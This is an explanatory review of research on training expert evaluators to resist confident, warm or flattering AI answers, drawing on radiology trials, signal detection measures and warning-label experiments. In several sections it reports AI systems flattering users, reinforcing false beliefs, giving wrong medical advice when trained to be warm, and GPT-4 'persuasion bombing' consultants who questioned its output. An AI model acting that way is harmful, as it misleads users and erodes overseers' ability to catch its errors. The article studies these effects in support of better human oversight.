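# Training expert evaluators to resist confident or warm AI answers

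## What does it mean to resist an AI's confidence or warmth, and how is it measured?

Research on training expert evaluators to resist confident or warm AI answers is a small field that draws on human-factors engineering, the psychology of advice and work on AI oversight. An expert evaluator uses professional knowledge to judge whether an AI's output in their field is sound, such as a physician reading a drafted diagnosis, an auditor checking a summary of accounts, or a rater whose scores a company uses to train its next model. Both the tone and the content of an answer can sway these evaluators. Researchers have tried several kinds of training, and at least one working rule, to keep tone from influencing their judgments.

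In May 2024, Google researchers published a paper introducing Med-Gemini, a family of AI models for medical work. The paper included a finding that the system had drafted from a head scan: "old left basilar ganglia infarct". The phrase has the parts a radiologist expects (age, side, site, lesion) and no hedge, but the brain has no basilar ganglia. According to InsideHook's *Google's Medical AI Hallucinated a Nonexistent Part of the Brain*, the term blends the basal ganglia with the basilar artery, a quite different structure. The report in the AI Incident Database says nobody at Google caught the mistake in the paper or in the blog post announcing it. Bryan Moore, a board-certified neurologist, caught it more than a year later, according to Futurism's *Heads, Shoulders, Knees, and Basilar Ganglia*. Google called it a misspelling of "basal" that the model had picked up from its training data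 and said the meaning of the report was unchanged, but some medical professionals called the mistake dangerous.

One episode can't show that the Google team missed the error because the sentence was fluent. People also read past misspellings in human prose, and nobody showed the team a more hesitant version of the same finding. Nor does anyone know how many correct findings Moore would have queried that day. Without that number, we can't tell whether Moore is good at separating errors from correct findings, since an evaluator who queries everything will also catch every error.

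### Framing, deference and justified trust

Framing is the manner of an answer (its confidence, warmth, flattery or fluency) as distinct from its content. "The lesion is benign" and "This is clearly benign, and you were right to suspect so" give the same diagnosis, but the second adds assurance and a compliment. An evaluator resists the framing if they accept both answers or reject both. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter users even when they are wrong. It can affect content as well as framing, because the AI may change the diagnosis to suit the user.

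An AI's confidence can also be useful evidence, if the system sounds surer on the questions it more often gets right. An evaluator who learns to ignore that confidence loses the evidence. An experimenter who wants to study persuasion alone therefore has to make the cue unrelated to whether the AI is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) did this for a cue related to confidence. In the experiment, 240 lay people judged used-car prices with advice from GPT-5.1. Some of them saw two partial assessments, one from the photographs and one from the specifications, beside the overall verdict. Agreement between the two looked reassuring, but the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether the assessments agreed or conflicted.

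Most studies do not separate the two so cleanly. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, either unaided or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. When GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw it at the top of a list of five gave the same wrong diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was sound. The figure was about 30% for those who saw step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% for those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. But the groups were not judging the same content, since GPT-4 was right in 65% of cases in the list format (counting its first choice), 80% in the step-by-step format and 75% in the plain one. A list of five candidates also gives a radiologist different information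 from a chain of reasoning. When the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was uniformly right or uniformly wrong across formats, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant, which they attribute to the loss of the cases where advice mattered most. The trial included no training, and it varied the format of the advice without isolating its manner.

Deference means accepting an AI's answer in place of one's own judgement, whether or not the answer is right. It is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to use it, or think highly of one that merely agrees with him. Trust is justified when it matches how well the system performs, and deference can then be sensible. In one dataset on spotting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were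 right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so the people would have done better to defer more often. But an evaluator is there to catch the AI's errors, and one who always defers is right exactly as often as the AI and catches none of them.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, and so follow it even when it is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea to aviation research and then to clinical decision support. It suggests that fluent, assured language plausibly makes the bias worse, but the studies it identified had not tested this directly. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to enable human overseers to be aware of the bias, while organisations that deploy the systems must choose overseers with the necessary skills and competence. Awareness is a modest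 goal, because a radiologist who knows about automation bias can still fail to notice a wrong diagnosis.

Experts also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which experts tend to discount good recommendations, with experienced radiologists more likely to ignore correct AI advice when it contradicts their first diagnosis. The paper's own experiment sorted people by how expert they felt in personal finance, so its results bear more on self-confidence than on credentials. Appropriate reliance means accepting AI output when it is sound and rejecting it when it is flawed, so a programme that gets experts to accept less flawed output by making them reject more sound output has not clearly helped.

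### Changing the person or changing the procedure

Most of the remedies try to change the evaluator. Warnings tell her that the AI may be wrong, or may sound surer than it should. Debiasing instruction teaches her about a bias and how to counter it before she starts the task. Courses in using AI cover how the systems work, where they fail and how to check their output. Some researchers have tested these courses by giving physicians erroneous advice afterwards. Calibration feedback shows an evaluator how well her stated confidence matches the share of her judgements that prove right. In error-exposure training, which includes red-team training of evaluators, she practises on output that the trainers know to be flawed or manipulative, and they then tell her what was wrong with it.

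Under the judgement-first procedure, the evaluator records her own answer before seeing the AI's. Unlike training, this could help someone who has learnt nothing. A trial of training should therefore test whether evaluators still do better a month later, on another system and without reminders, while a trial of the procedure need only test whether it works when someone enforces it.

### Four outcomes and two numbers

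An evaluator can accept sound output, reject sound output, accept flawed output or reject flawed output, and any measure that merges these outcomes loses information. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. With the same rate of following, people are right in every case if all their overrides fall on the AI's errors, but in only 33.3% of cases if all their overrides fall on its correct answers.

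Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study perception, turns the four outcomes into two numbers. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, brought it to the oversight of AI, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses it to describe monitoring, with gaps in training among the reasons why an overseer may miss the relevant cues. The first number is discrimination, the ability to tell sound output from flawed output:

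d′ = z(share of sound output accepted) − z(share of flawed output accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The idea behind the formula is that each output leaves the evaluator with some impression of soundness. Sound outputs leave a stronger impression on average than unsound ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap, forming two bell curves with separate peaks. In the basic version of the theory, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out, the curves have equal width and d′ is the distance between their peaks. When d′ is zero, the evaluator can't tell sound outputs from unsound ones.

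The second number is the acceptance threshold, which is how strong her impression must be for her to say yes. It describes how readily she accepts output of any kind. The usual index, c, is minus one half of the sum of the same two z values. A negative c means that she accepts readily, and a positive c means that she is hard to convince. Some authors treat the flaw as the thing to detect, which reverses the sign of c but does not change d′. Training can move the peaks further apart, or it can move only the threshold.

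Suppose an evaluator reviews the same 100 outputs, 70 sound and 30 flawed, before and after training. The table shows two possible results of the training.

| Evaluator | Sound accepted (of 70) | Flawed accepted (of 30) | Correct decisions (of 100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 | 18 | 75 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| After training: blanket suspicion | 49 | 9 | 70 | 1.05 | 0.00 |
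| After training: better discrimination | 63 | 9 | 84 | 1.81 | −0.38 |

Before training, the evaluator accepts 63 of the 70 sound outputs (90%) and 18 of the 30 flawed ones (60%), so she makes 75 correct decisions. If training only makes her more suspicious of every output, she accepts 9 flawed ones instead of 18, but she also rejects 21 sound ones instead of 7. Her correct decisions fall to 70, the same number she would get by accepting everything unread, and d′ barely changes. If training improves her discrimination, she also accepts only 9 flawed outputs but still accepts 63 sound ones, which makes 84 correct decisions and a d′ of about 1.81.

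Without the 70 sound outputs, the two versions of the training would have identical results, because both cut the acceptance of flawed output from 18 in 30 to 9 in 30. A trial that uses only flawed output therefore cannot show whether evaluators became better at spotting flaws or just more suspicious of all output.

Suspicion may still be worth having. In the example, it leads the evaluator to reject 9 more flawed outputs and 14 more sound ones. That is worthwhile if accepting a flawed output does more than about 1.6 times the harm of rejecting a sound one, as it probably does in stroke care. But this is a choice of threshold, and a hospital might achieve it with one line of instruction instead of a course. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes the same distinction more generally, separating what people lose by relying too much or too little from what they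 lose by failing to tell one case from another. If the two errors are equally bad, the untrained evaluator in the table already has close to the best threshold for a set of outputs that is 70% sound (the optimum is a c of about −0.82), so only better discrimination could raise her score by much.

### When a shifted threshold passes for skill

The Bad News Game is an online game that shows players weakened examples of the tricks behind misinformation and explains why they mislead. Basol and colleagues had people rate 18 false and 3 true simulated tweets before and after playing. Belief in the false tweets dropped, and the researchers concluded that the game improved people's ability to spot misinformation techniques. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with four student teams and 353 participants, who were randomly assigned to play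 the game or Tetris and rated 24 false and 8 true tweets. The original finding held up in all four replications. Among those who played the Bad News Game, ratings fell by 0.58 of a standard deviation for false tweets and 0.51 for true ones.

Discrimination, the ability to tell true items from false ones, did not improve. Graham and colleagues measured it across every possible cut-off on the rating scale, and their analysis favoured "no difference" between players and controls by about eight to one. Players instead became more reluctant to call anything true. One of the four teams found a slightly larger drop in ratings for false tweets (p = 0.04), but the pooled data did not support this. The study has a randomised training arm but includes neither experts nor AI answers, so it provides no direct evidence about physicians and chatbots. It does show that training can appear to work if only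 the ratings of false items are considered.

Training of this kind does not always have that result. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* includes a check for this problem. One of its treatments made people slightly better, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, at judging false statements that argued for delaying climate action, with no such change for true statements.

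A shift in the threshold towards acceptance can also make a result look better than it is. In the used-car experiment, correct decisions rose from 61.8% among people who saw only the overall verdict to 66.9% among those who also saw the partial assessments and written explanations. Acceptance of correct advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but acceptance of wrong advice also rose, from 56.2% to 64.6%. These pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.31 in the first group and 0.38 in the second, while c moves from about −0.31 to −0.56. People mostly just agreed more, which raised their accuracy because the AI was right three times in four, and accepting everything would have given 75% correct decisions.

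### Agreement is not yet deference

An evaluator who accepts an AI's wrong diagnosis may have deferred to the AI or may have reached the same diagnosis on her own. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that reliance can't be inferred from a person's final answer if their first answer already matched the AI's. Researchers therefore often ask for an answer before showing the advice and count only the cases where the two disagree. From these cases they calculate how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who were right keep their answer when the advice is wrong.

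Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, calculated both across ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, including dermatologists, endoscopists and many lay participants. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Those pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, which means that people discriminated weakly between right and wrong advice and were markedly reluctant to change their answers. The car buyers, measured over all their decisions, looked too willing to accept. The tasks may explain part of this contrast, but part surely comes from the counting, because cases of easy agreement are excluded from one measure and make up much of the other. A claim that experts "over-rely" on AI is therefore hard to interpret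 without knowing which decisions were counted.

Asking people for a first answer complicates the measurement, because this judgement-first procedure is also one of the remedies under test. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies in their review used a sequence of this kind, so most of what researchers know about reliance comes from people who were already working under a remedy. A group that works without AI, like the one in Spitzer and colleagues' study, avoids this problem by showing how often people make the same mistake on their own.

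### What a decisive trial needs

A trial that could settle whether training helps experts to resist framing would need five things.

1. Its participants are experts judging work in their own field. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, who have less knowledge to fall back on and perhaps less pride to overcome.

2. The framing varies while the content stays fixed. The same claim appears in an assured or warm version and in a plain one, and both versions occur with sound claims as well as with flawed ones. Otherwise trainees may simply learn to reject anything friendly, and the trial would record that as success.

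3. Chance decides who gets the training. The comparison group should spend the same time on something else, as the Tetris players did, because people may grow warier merely from rating things twice. Graham and colleagues saw a small shift of that sort in their control group.

4. The test mixes sound and flawed output, with enough of each. The researchers need a standard of soundness that does not depend on the AI (for the used cars, three independent automotive experts set it) and a mix that does not itself teach suspicion, as a test made up mostly of false items may do. Numbers matter here more than one might expect. If an AI is right in 80% of 20 cases, each evaluator meets only 4 flawed answers. Should she accept none of them, z is infinite and d′ has no value, so analysts commonly add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, as in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from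 source identity in online interaction* (2026). With that correction, accepting one flawed answer in place of none lowers her d′ by about 0.76. The entire gain from good training in the table above was 0.78. Individual scores from so short a test are close to worthless, and a trial has to use more items or estimate d′ across many evaluators at once.

5. A second test follows after a delay of weeks or months, with no reminder of the training. A test in the same session cannot distinguish a lasting skill from a caution that wears off by the next shift.

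## How do confident and warm answers sway expert judgement?

### Wrong advice with no persuasive manner

Experts follow wrong advice even when it isn't presented persuasively. Dratsch and colleagues showed this in a 2023 experiment, one of the nine studies at the centre of *Augmentation or erosion?*. In it, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers presented the suggestions as an AI's and made some of them wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

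A bare number contains no flattery or expression of confidence, so this is roughly the influence a suggestion has before any effect of framing. The size of that influence is harder to state because the gap between the two figures combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and it doesn't show how many of the same errors the radiologists would have made alone.

A smaller study of brain scans did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each rated 20 scans with and without an AI's markings. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable when working alone but only 23.3% when they saw the mark. The rate fell from 60% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced ones.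 Each of these figures rests on 30 readings, so the study is weak evidence that seniority protects anyone completely. In the mammography experiment, very experienced readers given wrong suggestions did better than inexperienced ones but still chose the wrong category more than half the time. The results may also differ because a false mark gives a senior reader a definite spot to inspect, where she may recognise a harmless variant, while a wrong category doesn't show her where to look.

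Neither experiment tested a persuasive manner or any training, but both provide a baseline. If a trial shows experts a confident wrong answer without a plain version for comparison, researchers can't tell whether the confidence or the suggestion alone swayed them.

### Confidence read as evidence of accuracy

A person's confidence usually carries some information, because we expect speakers to hold back when they are unsure. Philosophers of language call this norm the maxim of quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that listeners who rely on the norm can be misled by a source that doesn't follow it. The paper draws on research in which people relied on a witness's confidence even when the testimony contained contradictions or faulty logic. It suggests that AI answers may be compelling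 for the same reason, although a language model's confident phrasing comes from patterns in text and from training that rewarded answers people liked.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes more direct evidence from an earlier study of an AI search engine, in which first-person expressions of uncertainty lowered people's trust in the system and their agreement with its answers. The drop in agreement is useful only if people mainly stopped agreeing with wrong answers, and the overall figure doesn't show whether they did.

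The effect of a confident tone depends on which outputs have it. Suppose an evaluator accepts 90% of sound outputs and 30% of flawed ones when all are plainly worded, and that a confident tone adds half a standard deviation to her impression of soundness. The table shows how the tone affects her discrimination (d′) and acceptance threshold (c).

| Where the assured tone appears | Sound accepted | Flawed accepted | d′ | c |
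|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| On every output | 96% | 49% | 1.81 | −0.88 |
| Only on flawed outputs | 90% | 49% | 1.31 | −0.63 |
| Only on sound outputs | 96% | 30% | 2.31 | −0.63 |

If the AI sounds sure of everything, an expert evaluator accepts many more flawed answers but is no worse at telling them from sound ones. Being more cautious overall would exactly undo the damage, and she wouldn't need to learn anything about tone. If the AI sounds sure mainly when its answers are flawed, more caution would also make her reject sound answers, so she has to stop responding to the tone itself. If it sounds sure mainly when its answers are sound, training her to ignore confidence would make her judgement worse. So a course that teaches experts to discount confidence might help with one system and do harm with another.

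### Warmth and the feeling of being understood

Warm answers are thought to persuade by making the source feel closer and easier to trust. In the stereotype content model, a theory from social psychology, people judge others on warmth and competence, and researchers have applied the model to computers. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier work in which warmth raised acceptance of AI answers mainly when people were uncertain, which is when evaluators most need their own judgement.

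In their own experiment, 407 British adults read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants approved or rejected this budget, rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100, and then questioned an assistant built on GPT-5.4. The assistant always drew on the same prewritten arguments that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Random assignment determined whether it was warm (it praised the question and used emojis) or neutral, and whether it explained its points through the participant's work, studies or hobbies. Participants then decided on the budget and rated their confidence again.

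The neutral, untailored assistant lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or personal tailoring alone reduced this effect by about 7 points. With both, the estimated effect was 3.6 points smaller, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.285). Yazan and colleagues suggest that the neutral, untailored assistant may have seemed cold but competent, or that praise and tailoring revealed an intent to persuade.

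These effects are fragile. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a standardised effect of 0.20 for either cue, but the effects it found were only about 0.15. They were no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the answers, though this adjustment is hard to interpret because length and readability changed along with the manner. Emojis and "Great question" are also crude forms of warmth, and may have made the assistant look less competent in a discussion of public money in a way that a tactful compliment to a physician would not.

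Unlike their ratings, people's decisions did not differ detectably between the four assistants. Of those who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after the chat. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to the experts' position. Every participant talked to an assistant, so we don't know how many would have changed their minds just from being asked twice. But because people switched to rejection so much more often than to approval, the arguments probably caused most of the change. People who rated themselves more familiar with AI followed the assistant more often, even though they thought it less competent, which counts against the idea that familiarity protects people.

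The participants were members of the public with no prior knowledge of the scheme, and neither the experts nor the assistant had a correct answer. The experiment therefore shows that manner influenced participants, but it can't show whether warmth made them worse at spotting flaws. Unlike the mammography study, it isolates the effect of manner but doesn't test experts.

A spoken-dialogue experiment also casts doubt on the idea that flattery is what persuades people. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 616 people either to talk with GPT-4o about whether feminism had gone too far or to record their own views. Opinions moved towards whichever position the researchers had told the model to hold. Sycophancy appeared in nearly every conversation but had no association with opinion change, though it did shape how people felt about the exchange. This null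 result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers coded each conversation simply as sycophantic or not, which left few non-sycophantic conversations for comparison.

### When warm models make more mistakes

Tone may also change the content of a model's answers. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five major language models to write in a warmer, more empathetic style. The warm models gave more wrong answers, including problematic medical advice, and were about 40% more likely than the originals to reinforce a user's false belief. The effect was strongest when the user expressed sadness. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, one warm model answered that it "can sometimes provide relief".

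The researchers checked whether retraining had damaged the models in general. The warm versions did almost as well as the originals on two standard benchmarks and refused harmful requests at similar rates. The researchers also retrained some models to be colder, and these stayed as accurate or improved. General damage from retraining should have affected the cold models too, so warmth is the likely cause.

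This is the harder case for evaluators, because a warm model produces more flawed answers to catch and may make them more agreeable to read. If the flawed answers tend to be the warmer ones, warmth also reduces evaluators' discrimination between sound and flawed answers, as in the third row of the table. It is uncertain how much this affects professional work. A radiologist who asks for a summary of a scan does not usually tell the model that she is sad, and the near-normal benchmark scores suggest that impersonal questions suffer less. But she may mention the diagnosis she has in mind, and if it is wrong, a warm model may reinforce it. The study measured only the models' answers and included no human evaluators or training, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have caught the additional errors.

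### Agreeable advice that moved people away from their first view

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 participants ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing, forecasting share prices, updating probabilities and sharing money. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before making a final decision, they chatted with an ordinary AI, with one instructed to be more sycophantic, or with no AI at all.

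The ordinary AI flattered people and mostly took their side. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the participant's leaning than if it opposed that leaning. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 of a standard deviation closer together than they did without a chat. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 of a standard deviation. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the AI would push people apart.

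But when the researchers made the AI more sycophantic, the benefit disappeared, and choices were about as far apart as they had been with no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary AI gave people enough useful information to outweigh its flattery. Even a one-sided reply can include a point the user had missed.

This result is a reason to be cautious about treating an agreeable tone as proof of harm, but it may not carry over to experts. A physician already knows most of the considerations an AI could raise about a routine case, so she has less to gain from the information, while the flattery may work on her as well as on anyone. The risk is also different for evaluators. In this experiment the AI agreed with participants, and the worry was that they would grow too sure of their own views, whereas an evaluator's main worry is that she will accept the AI's view. Participants' shifts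 away from their first leanings could also reflect deference to the AI. The gain in accuracy suggests that these shifts were mostly justified, but the same openness would have reduced accuracy if the AI had usually been wrong.

### Fluent reasoning read as understanding

Many recent models generate a chain of thought, which is text laid out as steps of reasoning, before their answer. These steps can improve the answer, but they don't always match the computation that produced it, and companies often show users only a summary or a label such as "analysing".

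Lack and colleagues explain how such text might lead to deference. The steps resemble human deliberation, so the reader may come to see the AI as something that thinks, and therefore as something to which she could hand over a judgement. To defer, she must also believe that it knows more than she does. If she believes this strongly enough, she accepts the AI's conclusion in place of her own weighing of the case, rather than treating it as one more piece of evidence.

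This argument is conceptual, and Lack and colleagues say that a chain of thought does not necessarily increase deference. But they cite work suggesting that an explanation can raise trust even when its content is random. They recommend that companies stop asking models to give users reasons, and that AI literacy courses warn against relying on those reasons.

The evidence from radiologists doesn't support going so far. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning repeated its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. Ordinary readers can also respond to how good the reasons are. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the justification was bad.

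Much of the disagreement depends on how the reader uses the model's stated steps. They may mislead her if she takes them as a report of how the model reached its answer. She can instead treat them as an argument and check each claim against the scan, and then it matters much less whether the model really reasoned that way. Experts are best placed to do this, provided they have the time. A justification that an expert can recognise as bad may even help her, because it exposes an error that a bare answer would have hidden. Training would have to counter polished arguments whose flaws take more time to find than the evaluator is willing to spend.

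### Escalation when the evaluator objects

Evaluators who doubt an AI's answer often ask the AI about it. Randazzo and colleagues studied what happened when Boston Consulting Group consultants did this while using GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

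When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first gave more statistics and other material to support it. Under further pressure, it apologised, flattered the consultant and assured them it was making an effort, but kept the same conclusion. If the consultant still objected, GPT-4 used a wider mix of appeals. Some were meant to make it seem credible, for instance by showing calculations or treating errors as minor. Others added comparisons and precise-looking figures, or affirmed the consultant's judgement and described the work as something "we" were doing together. The researchers call this pattern persuasion bombing.

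Published accounts disagree about the sample size. Walsh reports that 72 consultants attempted to validate GPT-4's output, and Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, give the same number when describing the researchers' working paper. The abstract of Stackpole (2026), *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244, which Losey (2024), in *Report on the First Scientific Experiment*, reports as the number of consultants in a wider trial of GPT-4 at the same firm. The most likely explanation is that 72 of 244 consultants tried to validate the output, but none of these accounts confirms it. If so, the other 172 never challenged GPT-4 in a way that the researchers counted as validation, which might concern employers more than the escalation.

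The study involved experts of a kind and an AI with a clearly persuasive manner, but it included no training and no comparison with an AI that answered objections plainly. The published summaries also don't report how many consultants gave way. Steven Randazzo speaks of people who are persuaded or "simply beaten down enough" to accept the output, but without a count we know very little about how much GPT-4's behaviour changed the consultants' decisions. Downes (2026) raises two more objections: the model was the GPT-4 of 2023, and the business case may not have had a correct answer. The second is more serious for oversight. A firm defence of a reasonable recommendation isn't a fault, and we can't tell which consultants should have held out unless we know which recommendations were wrong.

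Better evidence shows that the volume of information persuades people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive. The researchers attributed the advantage to how quickly AI could produce large amounts of information. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. These people were experts in persuasion, and the experiments didn't test how well experts judge AI output. Still, the result fits the first stage that Randazzo and colleagues describe, since GPT-4 could add ten figures to an answer in seconds and a consultant might need an hour to check them.

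When GPT-4 escalated in this study, it kept its conclusion and used flattery to defend it, whereas sycophancy is usually described as giving way when the user objects. An evaluator who pushes back may meet either response, so she can infer little from a retreat or a firm defence about whether the first answer was sound.

Randazzo and colleagues advise companies to teach employees to recognise the tactics, to have them check facts outside the chat, and to ask the AI for neutral, academic answers instead of confident narratives. They also recommend "judge agents", separate AI systems that criticise the first one's output. They did not test any of these measures. Checking facts outside the chat has the clearest rationale, because a source such as an annual report, unlike the AI, can't respond to doubt with a new argument. The advice about neutral answers is less certain, because the neutral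 assistant in Yazan and colleagues' experiment was the most persuasive of the four.

Teaching employees to recognise the tactics could lead them to reject good advice along with bad, if they learn to dismiss every answer that shows the warning signs. The signs Ferrazzi and Smith list include confidence that rises after a challenge, answers that grow longer under scrutiny, and repeated returns to the same conclusion, all of which an AI could also show when defending a correct answer.

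## Do warnings and debiasing instruction reduce deference?

Randazzo and colleagues advise teaching consultants to recognise an AI's tactics. This approach, like a one-line warning above a chat window or an hour's lecture to physicians on automation bias, assumes that a person who knows about an influence on her judgement can notice it and correct for it.

### How knowing about a bias is supposed to help

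In *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994), the psychologists Wilson and Brekke set out what a person needs to correct for an unwanted influence on her judgement. She has to realise that the influence exists, want to undo it, know its direction and strength, and be able to adjust her judgement by that amount. She can learn from a warning that the influence exists and usually its direction, but seldom its strength.

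An evaluator may fail to correct for an AI's influence because she doesn't notice it. Sycophancy is especially easy to miss, since an answer that agrees with her looks correct. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025), novices solved problems with a sycophantic chatbot, and 71% did not notice the sycophancy. An expert knows more about the subject, so she should catch more errors of content, but it is less clear that she would be better at noticing flattery.

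She may also accept that the influence exists but think herself exempt. Psychologists call this the third-person effect, the belief that a message sways other people more than oneself, and professional pride probably strengthens it. A breakdown of the results by Conlon and Schwardmann gives a rough idea of how much existing awareness helps. Before the tasks, some of their participants had named sycophancy as a downside of AI. After chatting with the ordinary AI, people with opposite leanings ended up about 0.2 of a standard deviation closer together, whether or not they had named sycophancy. With the more sycophantic AI, those who had named it moved about 0.1 closer and the others hardly moved, but these estimates are too noisy to distinguish from zero. The study also didn't assign awareness at random, so the people who had it may have differed in other ways.

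The hardest step is knowing how far to correct. In the earlier example, an assured tone on every output added half a standard deviation to an evaluator's impression of soundness. If she raises her acceptance threshold by the same amount, she again accepts 90% of sound outputs and 30% of flawed ones. If the warning alarms her and she raises it by a whole standard deviation, she accepts only 78% of sound outputs and 15% of flawed ones. Her discrimination (d′) is 1.81 in both cases. To improve it, she would have to know which outputs have a misleading tone and correct more for those.

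### The warning-label experiment

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings on 2,610 people who had been in a dispute with someone. Each person discussed the dispute over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. The design came from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), in which people who chatted with a sycophantic AI were 10% less willing to repair the conflict than people who chatted with a non-sycophantic one, and 28% less willing when the conflict was hypothetical.

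The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four conditions, which differed only in the banner above the chat. The first group saw no banner, and the second read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The third read that the chatbot was an AI that "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and said how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to apologise, make things better or change something about themselves.

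The table shows each banner's effect compared with no banner, in standard deviations. Brackets give the 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | "AI, not human" | Sycophancy warning | Sycophancy warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the AI | Within ±0.08 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Within ±0.08 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | Within ±0.08 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
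| Likelihood of using it again | Within ±0.08 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any outcome. Both sycophancy warnings produced statistically significant drops in people's trust in the chatbot and in how objective they thought it was. Neither warning reliably changed how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

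Even the significant effects are small. A fall of 0.11 would move a person from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 46th percentile. The contrast between perception and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The fuller warning lowered perceived objectivity and people's belief that they were right by similar amounts, 0.11 and 0.09, although only the first was significant. Ibrahim and colleagues decided before the study to call an effect negligible only if the confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15. For people's belief that they were right, the intervals for both sycophancy warnings reach about 0.2, so a small benefit remains possible. The finding of no effect on repair is firmer, at least for the fuller warning, whose estimated effect was almost exactly zero.

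Ibrahim and colleagues offer three explanations, none of which their experiment tested directly. The first is that warnings affect how people deliberately assess the AI, while sycophancy works through their feelings. Their data give this some support, because neither warning made people feel less understood, validated or cared for. They also cite earlier research in which flattery influenced people who recognised it as insincere. The second explanation is that a general warning doesn't feel personally relevant, partly because of the third-person effect. The third is that a warning may make people wrongly think they understand the system, and so rely on it more. This seems the least likely here, because the estimates don't clearly show that the sycophancy warnings increased the AI's influence.

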